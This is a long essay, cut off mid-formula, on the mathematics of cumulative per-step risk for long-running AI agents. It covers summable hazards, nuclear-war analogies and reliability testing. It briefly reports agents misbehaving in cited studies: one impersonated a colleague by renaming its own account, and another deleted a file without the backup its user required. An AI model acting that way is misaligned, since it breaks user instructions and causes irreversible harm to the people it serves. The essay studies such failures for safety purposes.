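# Keeping a long-lived AI system safe: driving the risk per step toward zero, and whether a vanishing risk is enough

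## How small risks add up over a long life

A long-lived AI system acts for months or years, often with nobody watching each action. The usual example is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending messages, and carries them out through software tools. Every action has some chance of causing unacceptable and irreversible harm. In a well-built system that chance may be tiny, but a system that acts a million times takes that risk a million times. Engineers have long studied this problem in machines, as reliability engineering, and statisticians study it in human lifespans, as survival analysis. For AI systems, the question is how low the risk of each action must be, and how it must change over time, for the system to have a real chance of never failing.

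### Steps, unacceptable states and survival

A step is one occasion on which the system could fail. It can be an action, a decision, a software update or an hour of running, and the right choice depends on the kind of failure being counted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. All 98 actions in the run count as steps if the concern is wasted time. If the concern is outside damage, only the renaming and the misdirected message count, because no other action changed anything outside the agent.

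An unacceptable state is a condition that the system must never enter. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, describe a user who tells an agent to back up a file before deleting it. Many messages later, the agent deletes the file with no backup. They count "safety-critical opportunities" in steps, not turns of conversation. They treat a run as unsafe once it has entered an unacceptable state, even if somebody later repairs the damage. They also note that several permitted actions can combine to produce a forbidden state, so a list of forbidden actions will not catch everything.

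The risk per step, or hazard, is the probability that the system enters an unacceptable state at this step, given that it has not done so before. Call it h₁ for the first step, h₂ for the second, and so on. The survival probability S is the chance that the system has entered no unacceptable state so far. To survive N steps the system must survive the first, then the second having survived the first, and so on to the last, which gives a product:

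S(N) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

People often suppose that this formula holds only for independent steps, like tosses of a coin. It holds for dependent steps too, because the words "given that it has not done so before" put the dependence inside each h. What does go wrong is filling in the formula with risks that somebody measured on isolated steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on chains of linked software tasks, shows the size of the error. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 passed the subtasks 94.9% of the time when it met them singly. Multiplying that rate over a chain of twenty predicts success in about 35% of chains, and the model in fact succeeded in 72.7%. Some of the gap is an artefact, since the grading of chains skips some of the intermediate checks, and some is probably real competence. Either way, the observed figure corresponds to an average failure rate of about 1.6%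 per subtask given success so far, against 5.1% for subtasks taken alone. (These are failures to finish a job, which is a much milder thing than an unacceptable state, but the arithmetic is the same.)

### One in a million, a million times

Suppose a system takes a million steps, where each step is one action with a one-in-a-million risk of failure. Its chance of surviving them all is 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 0.368, so its chance of failure is about 63%.

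The figure 0.368 is approximately 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. For a small risk h, the chance of surviving one step, 1 − h, is very nearly e^(−h), and multiplying these factors adds their exponents. Over a million steps with a risk of one millionth each, the exponents add up to −1, so the chance of survival is about e^(−1). Survival falls faster when the risk per step is larger. Wang and colleagues note that a process that goes right 99% of the time at each step has less than an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If a failure in any copy counts, a thousand copies of a system taking a thousand actions each have the same exposure as one copy taking a million.

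A quicker way to estimate the chance of failure is to add the risks. The chance of failing somewhere in N steps is never more than the sum T = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N. The chance of failing exactly at step 500, for example, is h₅₀₀ times the chance of reaching that step, so it is at most h₅₀₀. The sum leaves out the chance of reaching each step, so it overstates the danger, but only slightly while survival is still close to certain. The true chance of failure always lies between 1 − e^(−T) and T. For a risk of one in a million per step, the figures are as follows.

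| Steps taken | Sum of the risks | True chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.995% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 300% | 95.0% |

Adding the individual risks overstates the total risk by at most half a percentage point when the sum is 10% or less. Once the sum reaches 100%, it is no longer informative. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University and a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, teaches the same shortcut with yearly risks of nuclear war. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2012) calculates that a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to roughly 10% over a century. He warns that the method breaks down at 1% a year, where addition gives 100% over a century but the right answer is about 63%.

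The sum is most useful to a designer for working backwards from an acceptable total risk to a risk per step. To keep the chance of failure over a million steps to at most 1%, the designer can keep the total of the risks to 1%, which allows an average of one in a hundred million per step. The sum may overstate the chance of failure but never understates it, even if the steps are not independent.

### Why a constant risk ends in failure

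If the risk per step stays at the same value h, the probability of surviving N steps is (1 − h)^N. For any h above zero, this probability shrinks toward zero as N grows, so a system that never stops will eventually fail with probability one.

In 1985, Hellman's *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette with the whole world at stake. With one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, and a fresh spin before each pull, the chance of death is 16.7% on the first pull, 66.5% within six pulls and 97.4% within twenty. Hellman counted every small war, every nuclear threat and every day on which a missile or computer might malfunction as another pull of the trigger. His later chapter in the book *Nuclear War* uses a gun with 600 chambers. Someone who plays once a day has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, and can expect to last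 600 days. The extra chambers only delay death, and the chance of lasting ten years is still only about one in 440.

*Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an essay that applies survival analysis to the human species, notes that under a constant hazard the expected remaining lifetime never changes. A player who has survived sixty pulls therefore has the same expected remaining lifetime as a beginner.

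In Russian roulette, the risk over time depends on how often the trigger is pulled as well as on the number of chambers. Hellman's *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) compares nuclear risk to this game, with the world pulling the trigger about once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine and once a year during it. With a six-chambered gun, that change alone would cut the expected wait before the gun fires from ninety years to six.

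In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow used this argument to predict, wrongly, that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recalls that prediction and objects that human events, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. On this view, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962.

This is a good point about history, but Shen and colleagues prove the result for AI agents without assuming independence. If the risk at every opportunity is at least some fixed ε above zero, whatever has happened so far, then the chance of failure within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. One crisis may lower the next risk and another may raise it, but the result holds as long as the risk never falls below ε. So the objection succeeds only if the lessons of each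 crisis can keep lowering the risk toward zero.

Hellman claimed too much when he wrote in 1985 that it makes no difference whether the probability "varies with time", so long as it stays above zero. Shen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the risk is one half at the first step, one quarter at the second, one eighth at the third, and so on. The risk is never zero, yet the chance of surviving every step, forever, is about 29%. Hellman's conclusion holds for a risk that is constant or never falls below some fixed level above zero, and he needed to argue that the world's risk is like that.

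Even when failure is certain eventually, it can be a long way off. The Strategist gives the example of a 1% chance of war every forty years and says the cumulative chance reaches 99% after 8,000 years. The correct figure is about 87%, and reaching 99% would take about 18,000 years.

A different mistake comes from confusing chance with ignorance. *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retracts its writer's earlier calculation that if running an AI system for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a chance of about 95%. This is right if the system takes a fresh 5% gamble each month. But suppose the 5% expresses doubt about which kind of system it is, with a 5% probability that it fails in the first month and a 95% probability that it never fails. Then the five-year risk is also 5%, because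 a system that survives the first month is the kind that never fails. Most real estimates probably mix chance and ignorance. Before compounding a monthly figure, one has to ask whether it would still apply to a system that had already run safely for a year.

### Failures that can be repaired and failures that cannot

This reasoning assumes that failure is permanent. Hellman used two diagrams to contrast permanent failure with the kind the world can recover from. Before nuclear weapons, the world could enter a global war and come out again, as it did in 1914–1918 and 1939–1945. Once nuclear weapons existed, he argued, the world could no longer come back from such a war, so the second diagram has no return arrow. Mathematicians call a state that a system can never leave an absorbing state.

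AI agents meet both sorts of failure in their ordinary work. A developer can reset a test database, as Wang and colleagues remark, but can't take back a sent message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common the permanent sort is. The company examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a software tool by an agent, and judged 0.8% of them (about 8,000) irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If permanent harm could come only from those calls, only one step in 125 would carry that risk. This is optimistic, because a series of reversible steps can still lead to an irreversible result, and because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls one at a time, without information about the wider system.

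The survival product is the wrong measure when operators can repair a failure. A service that breaks once a month and recovers within a minute may be acceptable, even though its chance of never breaking is close to zero. Such a service should be judged by how often it breaks and how long it stays broken.

Many real cases lie in between, because a repairable error can become permanent if it goes uncorrected for long enough. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run picks up an error with probability 3% per step, and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 5% per step. If nothing removes the errors, the chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps is about 10%. If each step also has a 25% chance of clearing the contamination, it is about 60%. The parameters are invented, but they illustrate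 both the benefit of repair and its limit. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of survival in the same model is only about 1%, even with repair. Repair at a fixed rate lowers the effective risk per step to a smaller constant, so permanent failure still becomes almost certain over a long enough run.

### Finite lives, unlimited lives and two ways out

A constant risk can be tolerable for a system with a fixed service life. Hellman gives a human example in a handout: if nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, a child with a life expectancy of 78 years has about a 7.8% chance of dying in one. Hellman thinks most people would reject that risk, but it is well short of certainty, and halving the yearly risk would roughly halve it. If a system has no end date, any constant risk above zero makes failure certain eventually, and halving the risk only doubles the expected time until it happens.

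One-off dangers do not add up over a long life. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* separates "state risks", which continue for as long as a condition lasts, from "transition risks", which occur once. A risky daily routine multiplies the system's chance of survival by a new factor every day, whereas a risky launch does so only once, however long the system runs afterwards.

One way for a system to have a real chance of never failing is for its risk per step to fall as it goes on. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989) that if the yearly risk shrinks by a constant factor, the probability that war ever happens stays below one, whatever the starting risk. In an example from the physicist Richard Garwin, a risk of 1% this year that falls each year to 80% of the previous year's level adds up to 5% over all time. But a falling risk is enough only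 if the risks of all future steps have a finite sum. Avenhaus and colleagues also found that war remains certain in the end if the yearly reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate.

Otherwise the number of dangerous steps has to be finite. Hellman's answer was that the only way to survive the game is to put down the gun. He added a third state to his diagram, a world that has given up war, with no arrow leading back. The operator of an AI system can do something similar on a smaller scale by retiring the system on a set date or permanently removing its power to take actions that could do irreversible harm.

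## How fast the risk per step must fall

Failure can be certain even if the risk per step falls toward zero. When each risk is below one, the system has a positive chance of never failing if and only if the risks are summable, meaning that their sum over all future steps is finite.

### Why the sum decides

The proof needs only the two bounds given earlier: 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), and the chance of failing at least once is never more than the sum of the risks of the individual steps.

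Suppose the sum of the risks per step is infinite. Multiplying the bound 1 − h ≤ e^(−h) over the first N steps gives S(N) ≤ e^(−T), where S(N) is the probability of surviving those steps and T is the sum of their risks. As N grows, T grows without limit, so e^(−T) and S(N) both shrink to zero.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Then after some step m, the remaining risks add up to at most one half, so a system that gets past step m has at least an even chance of never failing. The chance of getting past step m is a product of finitely many numbers, each positive because each risk is below one, so it is positive too. Multiplying the two chances gives a positive chance of never failing.

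Each step's risk must be below one, because a single step at which failure is certain would reduce the chance of never failing to zero. As long as this holds, the risks over any finite number of steps can greatly affect how large that chance is, but not whether it is positive.

The condition already appears in work on AI systems that modify themselves. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires the probability of accepting an unsafe change, summed over every change the system proposes, to be finite.

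### Schedules on either side of the line

Suppose the risk at step t is 1/(t+1), giving 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chances of surviving each step are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In their product, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of surviving all N steps is 1/(N+1). By the millionth step, the risk has fallen to about one in a million, but so has the chance of surviving that long.

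Squaring the risks gives the system an even chance of running forever, although every step still carries some risk. When the risk at step t is 1/(t+1)², the chance of surviving that step is t(t+2)/(t+1)². The same kind of cancelling then gives a chance of (N+2)/(2(N+1)) of surviving N steps, which approaches one half as N grows.

A schedule of steady safety improvements can still fail to keep a system safe. Suppose a system runs for ten steps with a 0.9 chance of surviving each, then a hundred steps at 0.99, then a thousand at 0.999, and so on. Because the blocks lengthen as fast as the risk per step falls, the risks in each block add up to one, and each block cuts the chance of survival to a little over a third. By the end of the sixth block, after about 1.1 million steps, the risk per step is one in a million, but the chance of having survived is about 0.23%. If each block were only five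 times as long as the one before, with the same risks per step, the risks over all blocks would add up to two, and the chance of never failing would be about 13%.

In Garwin's example, the risk of nuclear war falls fast enough that war never becomes certain. He gave the example at a discussion that Harper's published as *Is There A Way Out?* (1985), in answer to the claim that nuclear war was inevitable. If the risk falls by the same fraction each year, the yearly risks add up to the first year's risk divided by that fraction. A 1% risk that falls by a fifth each year therefore adds up to 0.01/0.2, or 5%. The exact chance of war is slightly lower, about 4.9%. If the risk fell by only 5% a year, the sum would be 20%. If it fell by 1% a year, the sum would be 100%, and the exact chance of war would be about 63%.

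If the yearly risk of nuclear war starts at 1% and halves every year, it adds up to 2% over all time, whether or not the risks of different years depend on one another. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) reports that some advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons argue otherwise. They say that even if the world halved the risk every year, it would never reach zero, so nuclear war would eventually become more likely than not. The political scientist Joseph Nye replies, as The Strategist does, that the risks of different years depend on one another, but the 2% total refutes the argument without that assumption.

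Nye then quotes Garwin's 5% and concludes that people can live moral lives with such a probability. The arithmetic is right, but the 5% depends on Garwin's condition that the yearly risk keeps falling on his schedule. The risk must be below one in a million after 42 years and continue to fall after that. If it levelled off at one in a million, war would again be certain eventually, though the average wait would be a million years.

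The schedules 1/(n ln n) and 1/(n ln² n) are close to the boundary between summable and non-summable risks, but only the second is summable. Here ln is the natural logarithm and ln² n is the square of ln n. Both schedules start at n = 3, because the second formula gives a value above one at n = 2. By the time n reaches a million, both risks are below one in ten million, and the chance of having survived is about 6% on the first schedule and 35% on the second. When n reaches a trillion, the chances are about 3% and 33%. In the long run, the chance of survival falls toward zero on the first schedule and toward about 32% on the second.

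The difference is easier to see if we group the steps by doublings of the system's age. On the schedule 1/(n ln n), the risks between n = 2^k and n = 2^(k+1) add up to roughly 1/k, up to a constant factor, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. On the schedule 1/(n ln² n), they add up to roughly 1/k², which has a finite sum over all doublings. With a risk of 1/(t+1), every doubling carries about the same total risk and halves the chance of survival. The risk per step must therefore fall faster than in inverse proportion to the system's age, and fast enough that the total risks for successive doublings have a finite sum.

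### A positive chance can be a poor one

Summability guarantees only that the chance of surviving forever is above zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) is a mathematical study of how anything from a data archive to a civilization might last forever. Eubanks measures the total risk in a summable schedule in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite schedule. For Garwin's schedule the figure is about five, so all of future history on that schedule is about as dangerous as five years at today's 1% risk.

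Eubanks also describes a family of summable schedules in which the risk falls roughly as 1/n^(1+ε), for any ε above zero. The table applies his formula to a system with a 1% risk at its first step.

| Risk falls roughly as | Equivalent number of steps at 1% | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 1.6 | 98.4% |
| 1/n^1.1 | 10.6 | 89.9% |
| 1/n^1.01 | 100.6 | 36.4% |
| 1/n^1.001 | 1,000.6 | 0.004% |
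| 1/n | infinite | 0 |

The schedule 1/n^1.001 is summable, but its sum is about 1,000, so it is too dangerous to use. Anyone who claims that a system's risks are summable should therefore also give the sum.

When the risk falls quickly, most of the sum lies in the first few steps. On Garwin's schedule 49% of it falls in the first three years and 89% in the first ten. With a risk of 1/(t+1)², a system has a 45% chance of failing within ten steps and only about a 5% chance of failing at any time after that. An operator who could run the first nine steps in a test environment, where failure does no lasting harm, would raise the system's chance of never failing from 50% to 91%. (This assumes that the risk falls during testing just as it would have in service, which is a lot to assume.)

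With a slow schedule, by contrast, most of the danger comes late. If the risk falls as 1/n^1.01, a system has an 87% chance of surviving its first million steps but only a 36% chance of surviving forever. The later danger is spread over so many steps that the risk at each one is too small to look alarming.

### When failures depend on one another

The theorem is closely related to the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two early twentieth-century results about events that can happen repeatedly, such as errors that an operator repairs each time. Stepanov gives both in their usual form in *Generalization of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many occur. If the events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then with probability one infinitely many occur.

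The result for finite sums holds even if the errors are not independent, because the probability of at least one error after a given step is never more than the sum of the remaining probabilities. When the total is finite, that remaining sum falls below any positive number at a late enough step. Infinitely many errors would require at least one error after every step, so the probability of infinitely many errors is zero.

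The result for infinite sums can fail without independence. The earlier system, which has a 5% chance of being the failing kind and otherwise never fails, is an example if the failing kind breaks a rule at every step. Viewed from the start, the probability of a violation is 5% at every step, so the sum is infinite, yet the system has a 95% chance of never breaking the rule. Summing the hazards gives the right answer, because they are 5% at the first step and zero afterwards, for a total of 5%.

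A finite sum of risks can also be misleading if each risk is the probability, viewed from the start, that the system's *first* failure happens at that step. These probabilities always have a finite sum, because together they make up the chance of ever failing, which cannot exceed one. With a hazard of 1/(t+1), for example, the probability that the first failure comes at step t is 1/(t(t+1)). These probabilities add up to exactly one, so failure is certain even though the series is summable. Whether a summable series of risks shows that the system has a chance of never failing therefore depends on what each probability is conditional on.

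As with the survival product, conditioning on survival removes the need for independence. *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains* (2013) traces the use of conditioning in place of independence to the French mathematician Paul Lévy in 1937. For AI agents, Shen and colleagues prove a version in which the risk may depend on everything the agent has done and seen. Suppose that after every safe history the risk at step k is at least ε_k. Then the chance of surviving k steps is at most (1 − ε_k) times the chance of surviving k − 1. If the ε_k have an infinite sum, the chance of surviving k steps falls to zero as k grows, by the exponential bound used earlier. This covers a fixed minimum risk, and also a minimum that falls toward zero too slowly for its sum to be finite.

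By the same reasoning, a designer can aim to keep the risk at each step at or below a fixed limit for that step, whatever the safe history up to that point. If every limit is below one and the limits have a finite sum, the chance of never failing is positive. Shen and colleagues also point out that an agent may enter a region of states verified to be safe forever, after which the risk at every step is zero. Their theorem does not show that all agents are bound to fail.

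### Rarer failures, finitely many failures and no failures

A long-lived system can keep failing forever even if its risk tends to zero, and a system that is certain to fail only finitely many times can still fail. The two simple schedules show this for repairable errors. Suppose the errors are independent and the probability of one at step t is 1/(t+1). The risk tends to zero, but the system makes about 13 errors on average in its first million steps and infinitely many in the end. If the probability is instead 1/(t+1)², the system is certain to make only finitely many errors, about 0.64 on average over its whole life. It still has a 50% chance of making at least one, so a guarantee of finitely many errors offers very little protection if the first error is fatal.

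Much of machine learning theory sets an even weaker goal. In online learning, an agent improves while it acts, and theorists measure its regret, the gap between its performance and some standard of comparison. The usual goal is for the average regret per step to go to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this allows an agent to make any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as they become rare enough. An agent that makes a thousand mistakes in its first million steps and ten thousand in its first hundred million is improving by this measure. A falling average doesn't make the agent safe if any one of its mistakes could be irreparable.

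Plaut and his co-authors therefore score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, the survival product again. The agent can ask a mentor what to do. They first prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero can be driven to almost certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They then show that the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often if the mentor's way of acting can be learned in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, and if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. Under these conditions, the *total* extra chance of catastrophe goes to zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea as following an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and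 asking for help in unfamiliar ones. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, however, so an agent that matches a mentor with a constant risk of catastrophe has a constant risk too.

Michael Cohen's forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* distinguishes eventual safety from lifetime safety. Cohen had shown that, under certain assumptions, a particular agent would become harmless in the long run with probability one. He wanted an agent that was safe for its entire life, but argued that this was very hard to get. Even if a machine correctly learns from observation what people value, some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everybody was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so there is a tiny but nonzero chance that they flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence. We therefore can't say that the machine is safe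 for life with probability one. Cohen thought it would still be safe eventually, because over time the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny value that a competent learner could allow for.

Some of the disagreement in the replies came from the phrase "not safe with probability 1", which can mean either that the machine is certain to fail or that it is not certain to be safe. Cohen meant the second, and said he was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays.

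One commenter doubted that a possible event of this kind must become certain over the lifetime of the universe. The commenter's example was that a number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly 1, but the probability of this is zero, whereas Cohen's bit flips have a probability above zero. Perhaps the most useful remark in the exchange is the commenter's suggestion that a machine with more data would need more false data to change its conclusions. Suppose bits flip independently. If the number of flips needed grows in proportion to the machine's age, the risk shrinks by a constant factor at each step, as in Garwin's example, and is summable. If some fixed number of flips is always enough, the risk stays above a fixed level greater than zero, and a machine that runs forever is certain to be corrupted.

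Cohen asked whether there was anything to aim for beyond eventual safety. A commenter proposed "probably approximately correct" bounds, under which the agent is close to optimal by a stated time with a stated probability. Unlike an eventual guarantee, such a bound gives a time by which the agent should behave well, but it doesn't cover the period before then. Another reply pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy (2017) developed in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* and related work. The agent hands a decision to an advisor whenever it is not confident that an action is safe. In the version described in the replies, the agent demands more confidence the further ahead it plans, which is right because a longer life leaves less room for risk at each step. The approach requires an advisor who never, or only very rarely, falls into a trap.

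The summability theorem suggests another answer to Cohen's question, which is to keep the sum of all future hazards below a small number δ. The system is then safe for its entire life with probability at least 1 − δ. Cosmic rays rule out certainty, but this guarantee is much stronger than eventual safety, which allows a disaster on the first day.

A guarantee about long-run performance can even make an agent less safe over its lifetime. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that are certain to perform as well as possible in the long run in any environment. The paper proves that such an agent must try everything infinitely often to be sure of missing nothing. It therefore eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become impossible for it to bring about. This includes its own destruction, so the agent ends up either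 destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer cause it.

### Why a past record cannot settle the matter

An engineer cannot tell from a finite record of risks whether the series is summable, because that depends only on its tail. Suppose the engineer knew the exact risk at each of a system's first billion steps. The series would be summable if the risk were zero from then on, but not if it stayed at one in a trillion forever. Real engineers know far less, because, as Plaut and colleagues observe, they see only whether a catastrophe happened, never how probable it was.

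Fitting a curve to the falling risk cannot show whether the system is certain to fail eventually. On the schedules 1/(n ln n) and 1/(n ln² n), the risks at the millionth step are about one in 14 million and one in 190 million. An engineer who could measure risks that small might tell the two schedules apart. But if the risk followed 1/(n ln² n) for a billion steps and 1/(n ln n) afterwards, the system would pass every test up to the billionth step and still be certain to fail eventually.

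Eubanks illustrates the difficulty with a game in which a player survives by predicting its environment. Acting on odd-numbered turns is safe at first, and the player learns to rely on it, but the environment turns deadly on turn 999 and on every later odd multiple of 999. Nothing in the first 998 turns reveals the exception. Eubanks concludes that a warning that such a pattern may end has to come from outside the pattern. A claim that risks are summable likewise needs outside support. There has to be a reason why the risk will keep falling, such as a rule that tightens the checks at a fixed rate as the system ages, and grounds for believing the rule will stay in force.

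## Estimating a very small risk per step

A step is one trial under realistic conditions, such as an action, a mile of driving or an hour of flight. The most direct way to check that a system's risk is one in a billion per step is to run it for a long time and count the failures. If there are none, we can calculate a statistical upper limit on the risk, but getting a very low limit requires an enormous number of steps.

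### The rule of three

If a system has a constant risk h per step and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through n steps without failing is (1 − h)^n, or about e^(−hn). That chance drops to 5% when hn reaches ln 20, which is about 3. A system with a risk of 3/n or more per step would therefore fail at least once in about 95% or more of n-step tests. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk after n steps without a failure, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

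Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most one in a billion per step takes 3 billion steps without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 4.6 billion. If the system fails once during the test, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 billion steps in total.

Self-driving cars illustrate how much safe operation it takes to establish that a risk is very small. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. Strigini (2021) gives the equivalent in time: 100 cars driving at 25 miles an hour, day and night, for 12.5 years.

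A low limit on the risk per step may still allow a high risk over a lifetime. After n clean steps, the risk per step could be as high as 3/n, and at that risk the chance of surviving another n steps is only 5%. If the total risk over a life of N steps must not exceed 1%, the average risk per step can be at most about 0.01/N. Confirming that takes 300N clean steps, or 300 lifetimes of testing.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular system's risk is below the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible a low risk was before the test began.

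### Why ordinary testing falls short

Two papers in 1993 argued that testing cannot confirm that the most critical software is as reliable as society requires. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, uses the example of an aircraft system, which might be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

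Testing can take impractically long even if testers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first fix and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Progress slows because the most frequent bugs appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures.

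Testing faster than real time helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if testers could run it at ten inputs a second. Some AI agents may be closer to this case than flight controls are, since a developer can run thousands of copies in simulation. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that testing in simulation shifts the doubt to the simulator and to the "test oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result was correct. If the oracle cannot detect some kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

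They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that some readers had drawn from their earlier paper. The lowest risk testers can confirm depends on the system and the available evidence. For self-driving cars, *CUBICS* (2026) still calls it impractical to show by mileage alone that catastrophic events are rare.

### What a clean record predicts

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the risk, and updates it as evidence comes in. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every value of h between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each clean step multiplies the weight on h by 1 − h, so after n clean steps the predicted risk is the average of h under the weights (1 − h)^n:

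risk at the next step = ∫ h(1 − h)^n dh ÷ ∫ (1 − h)^n dh = 1/(n + 2)

If every earlier step was clean, the predicted risk at step t is 1/(t+1). After 999 clean steps, for example, the predicted risk at the next one is 1 in 1,001. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the predicted chance of surviving forever is zero, however long the clean record.

After n clean steps, the chance of m more is (n+1)/(n+m+1), so a system with a long clean record has roughly an even chance of doubling it. Littlewood and Strigini derive a similar result for running time. After 1,000 clean hours, an observer with no prior knowledge should give the program an even chance of another 1,000. To give it an even chance of another billion hours, the observer would first need to see a billion clean hours.

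A more favourable prior can give a more optimistic prediction, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, an observer sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

The prediction can fall without the system getting safer. Downey's *Hazard and Survival* gives the example of a tumour with an average 2% yearly risk of turning malignant, where half of patients have a risk of 1% and half 3%. After a year without malignancy, the predicted risk for a patient falls to 1.99%, because the patient is now slightly more likely to be in the low-risk half, though the tumour itself has not changed. With more years free of malignancy, the prediction would approach 1% but never fall below it, because no patient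 has a lower risk.

### The probability of perfection

The long-run prediction changes if the prior gives the system some chance of being unable to fail. Suppose that chance is one half, and the other half of the prior is uniform over the risk per step. A perfect system is certain to pass 999 steps, while a fallible one passes them with probability 1/1,000, averaged over the uniform prior. After 999 steps without a failure, the odds that the system is perfect therefore rise from 1:1 to 1,000:1, a probability of about 99.9%. This is also the predicted chance of surviving forever, because a fallible system with a constant risk is certain to fail eventually.

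Before step t, the system has a 1/(t+1) chance of being fallible, and a fallible system has a 1/(t+1) chance of failing at that step. The predicted risk is the product of these, 1/(t+1)². This is the summable schedule that gives an even chance of never failing.

Software reliability researchers call the chance that a system is perfect its probability of perfection. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) defines a perfect system as one that will not fail however long it operates. Someone who is 99% sure that a system is perfect can be at least 99% sure that it will get through any number of uses without failing, whereas a limit on the risk per use has to become stricter as the number of uses grows to give the same assurance. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby used the probability of perfection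 to assess a complex system backed up by a simple one that may be perfect.

The idea also gives a rationale for how regulators approve critical software. Aviation authorities ask for careful design and checking, but not for statistical proof of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that cannot establish it. By 2011 they regarded good practice as evidence that the software has no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to test a theory of certification based on this view, in which confidence that the software has no faults supports a cautious prediction that it will run without failing.

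### Making the prediction conservative

The figure of 99.9% depends heavily on the uniform half of the prior. Under that half, a fallible system probably has a high risk per step, so it would almost certainly have failed within 999 steps. If a fallible system instead had a risk of one in a million per step, it would also nearly always survive 999 steps, and the predicted chance of surviving forever would stay at about 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that a prior can be pessimistic about the system and still lead to an optimistic conclusion. In the extreme case, if we assume that a faulty system fails every time, a single success proves that the system is perfect.

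Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a full prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an early form of it, starting from an expert's stated confidence in a claim about a system's failure probability. The assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the worst prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that if the assessor states only a chance P of perfection, the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single risk q. After n clean steps, the predicted chance of surviving m more is

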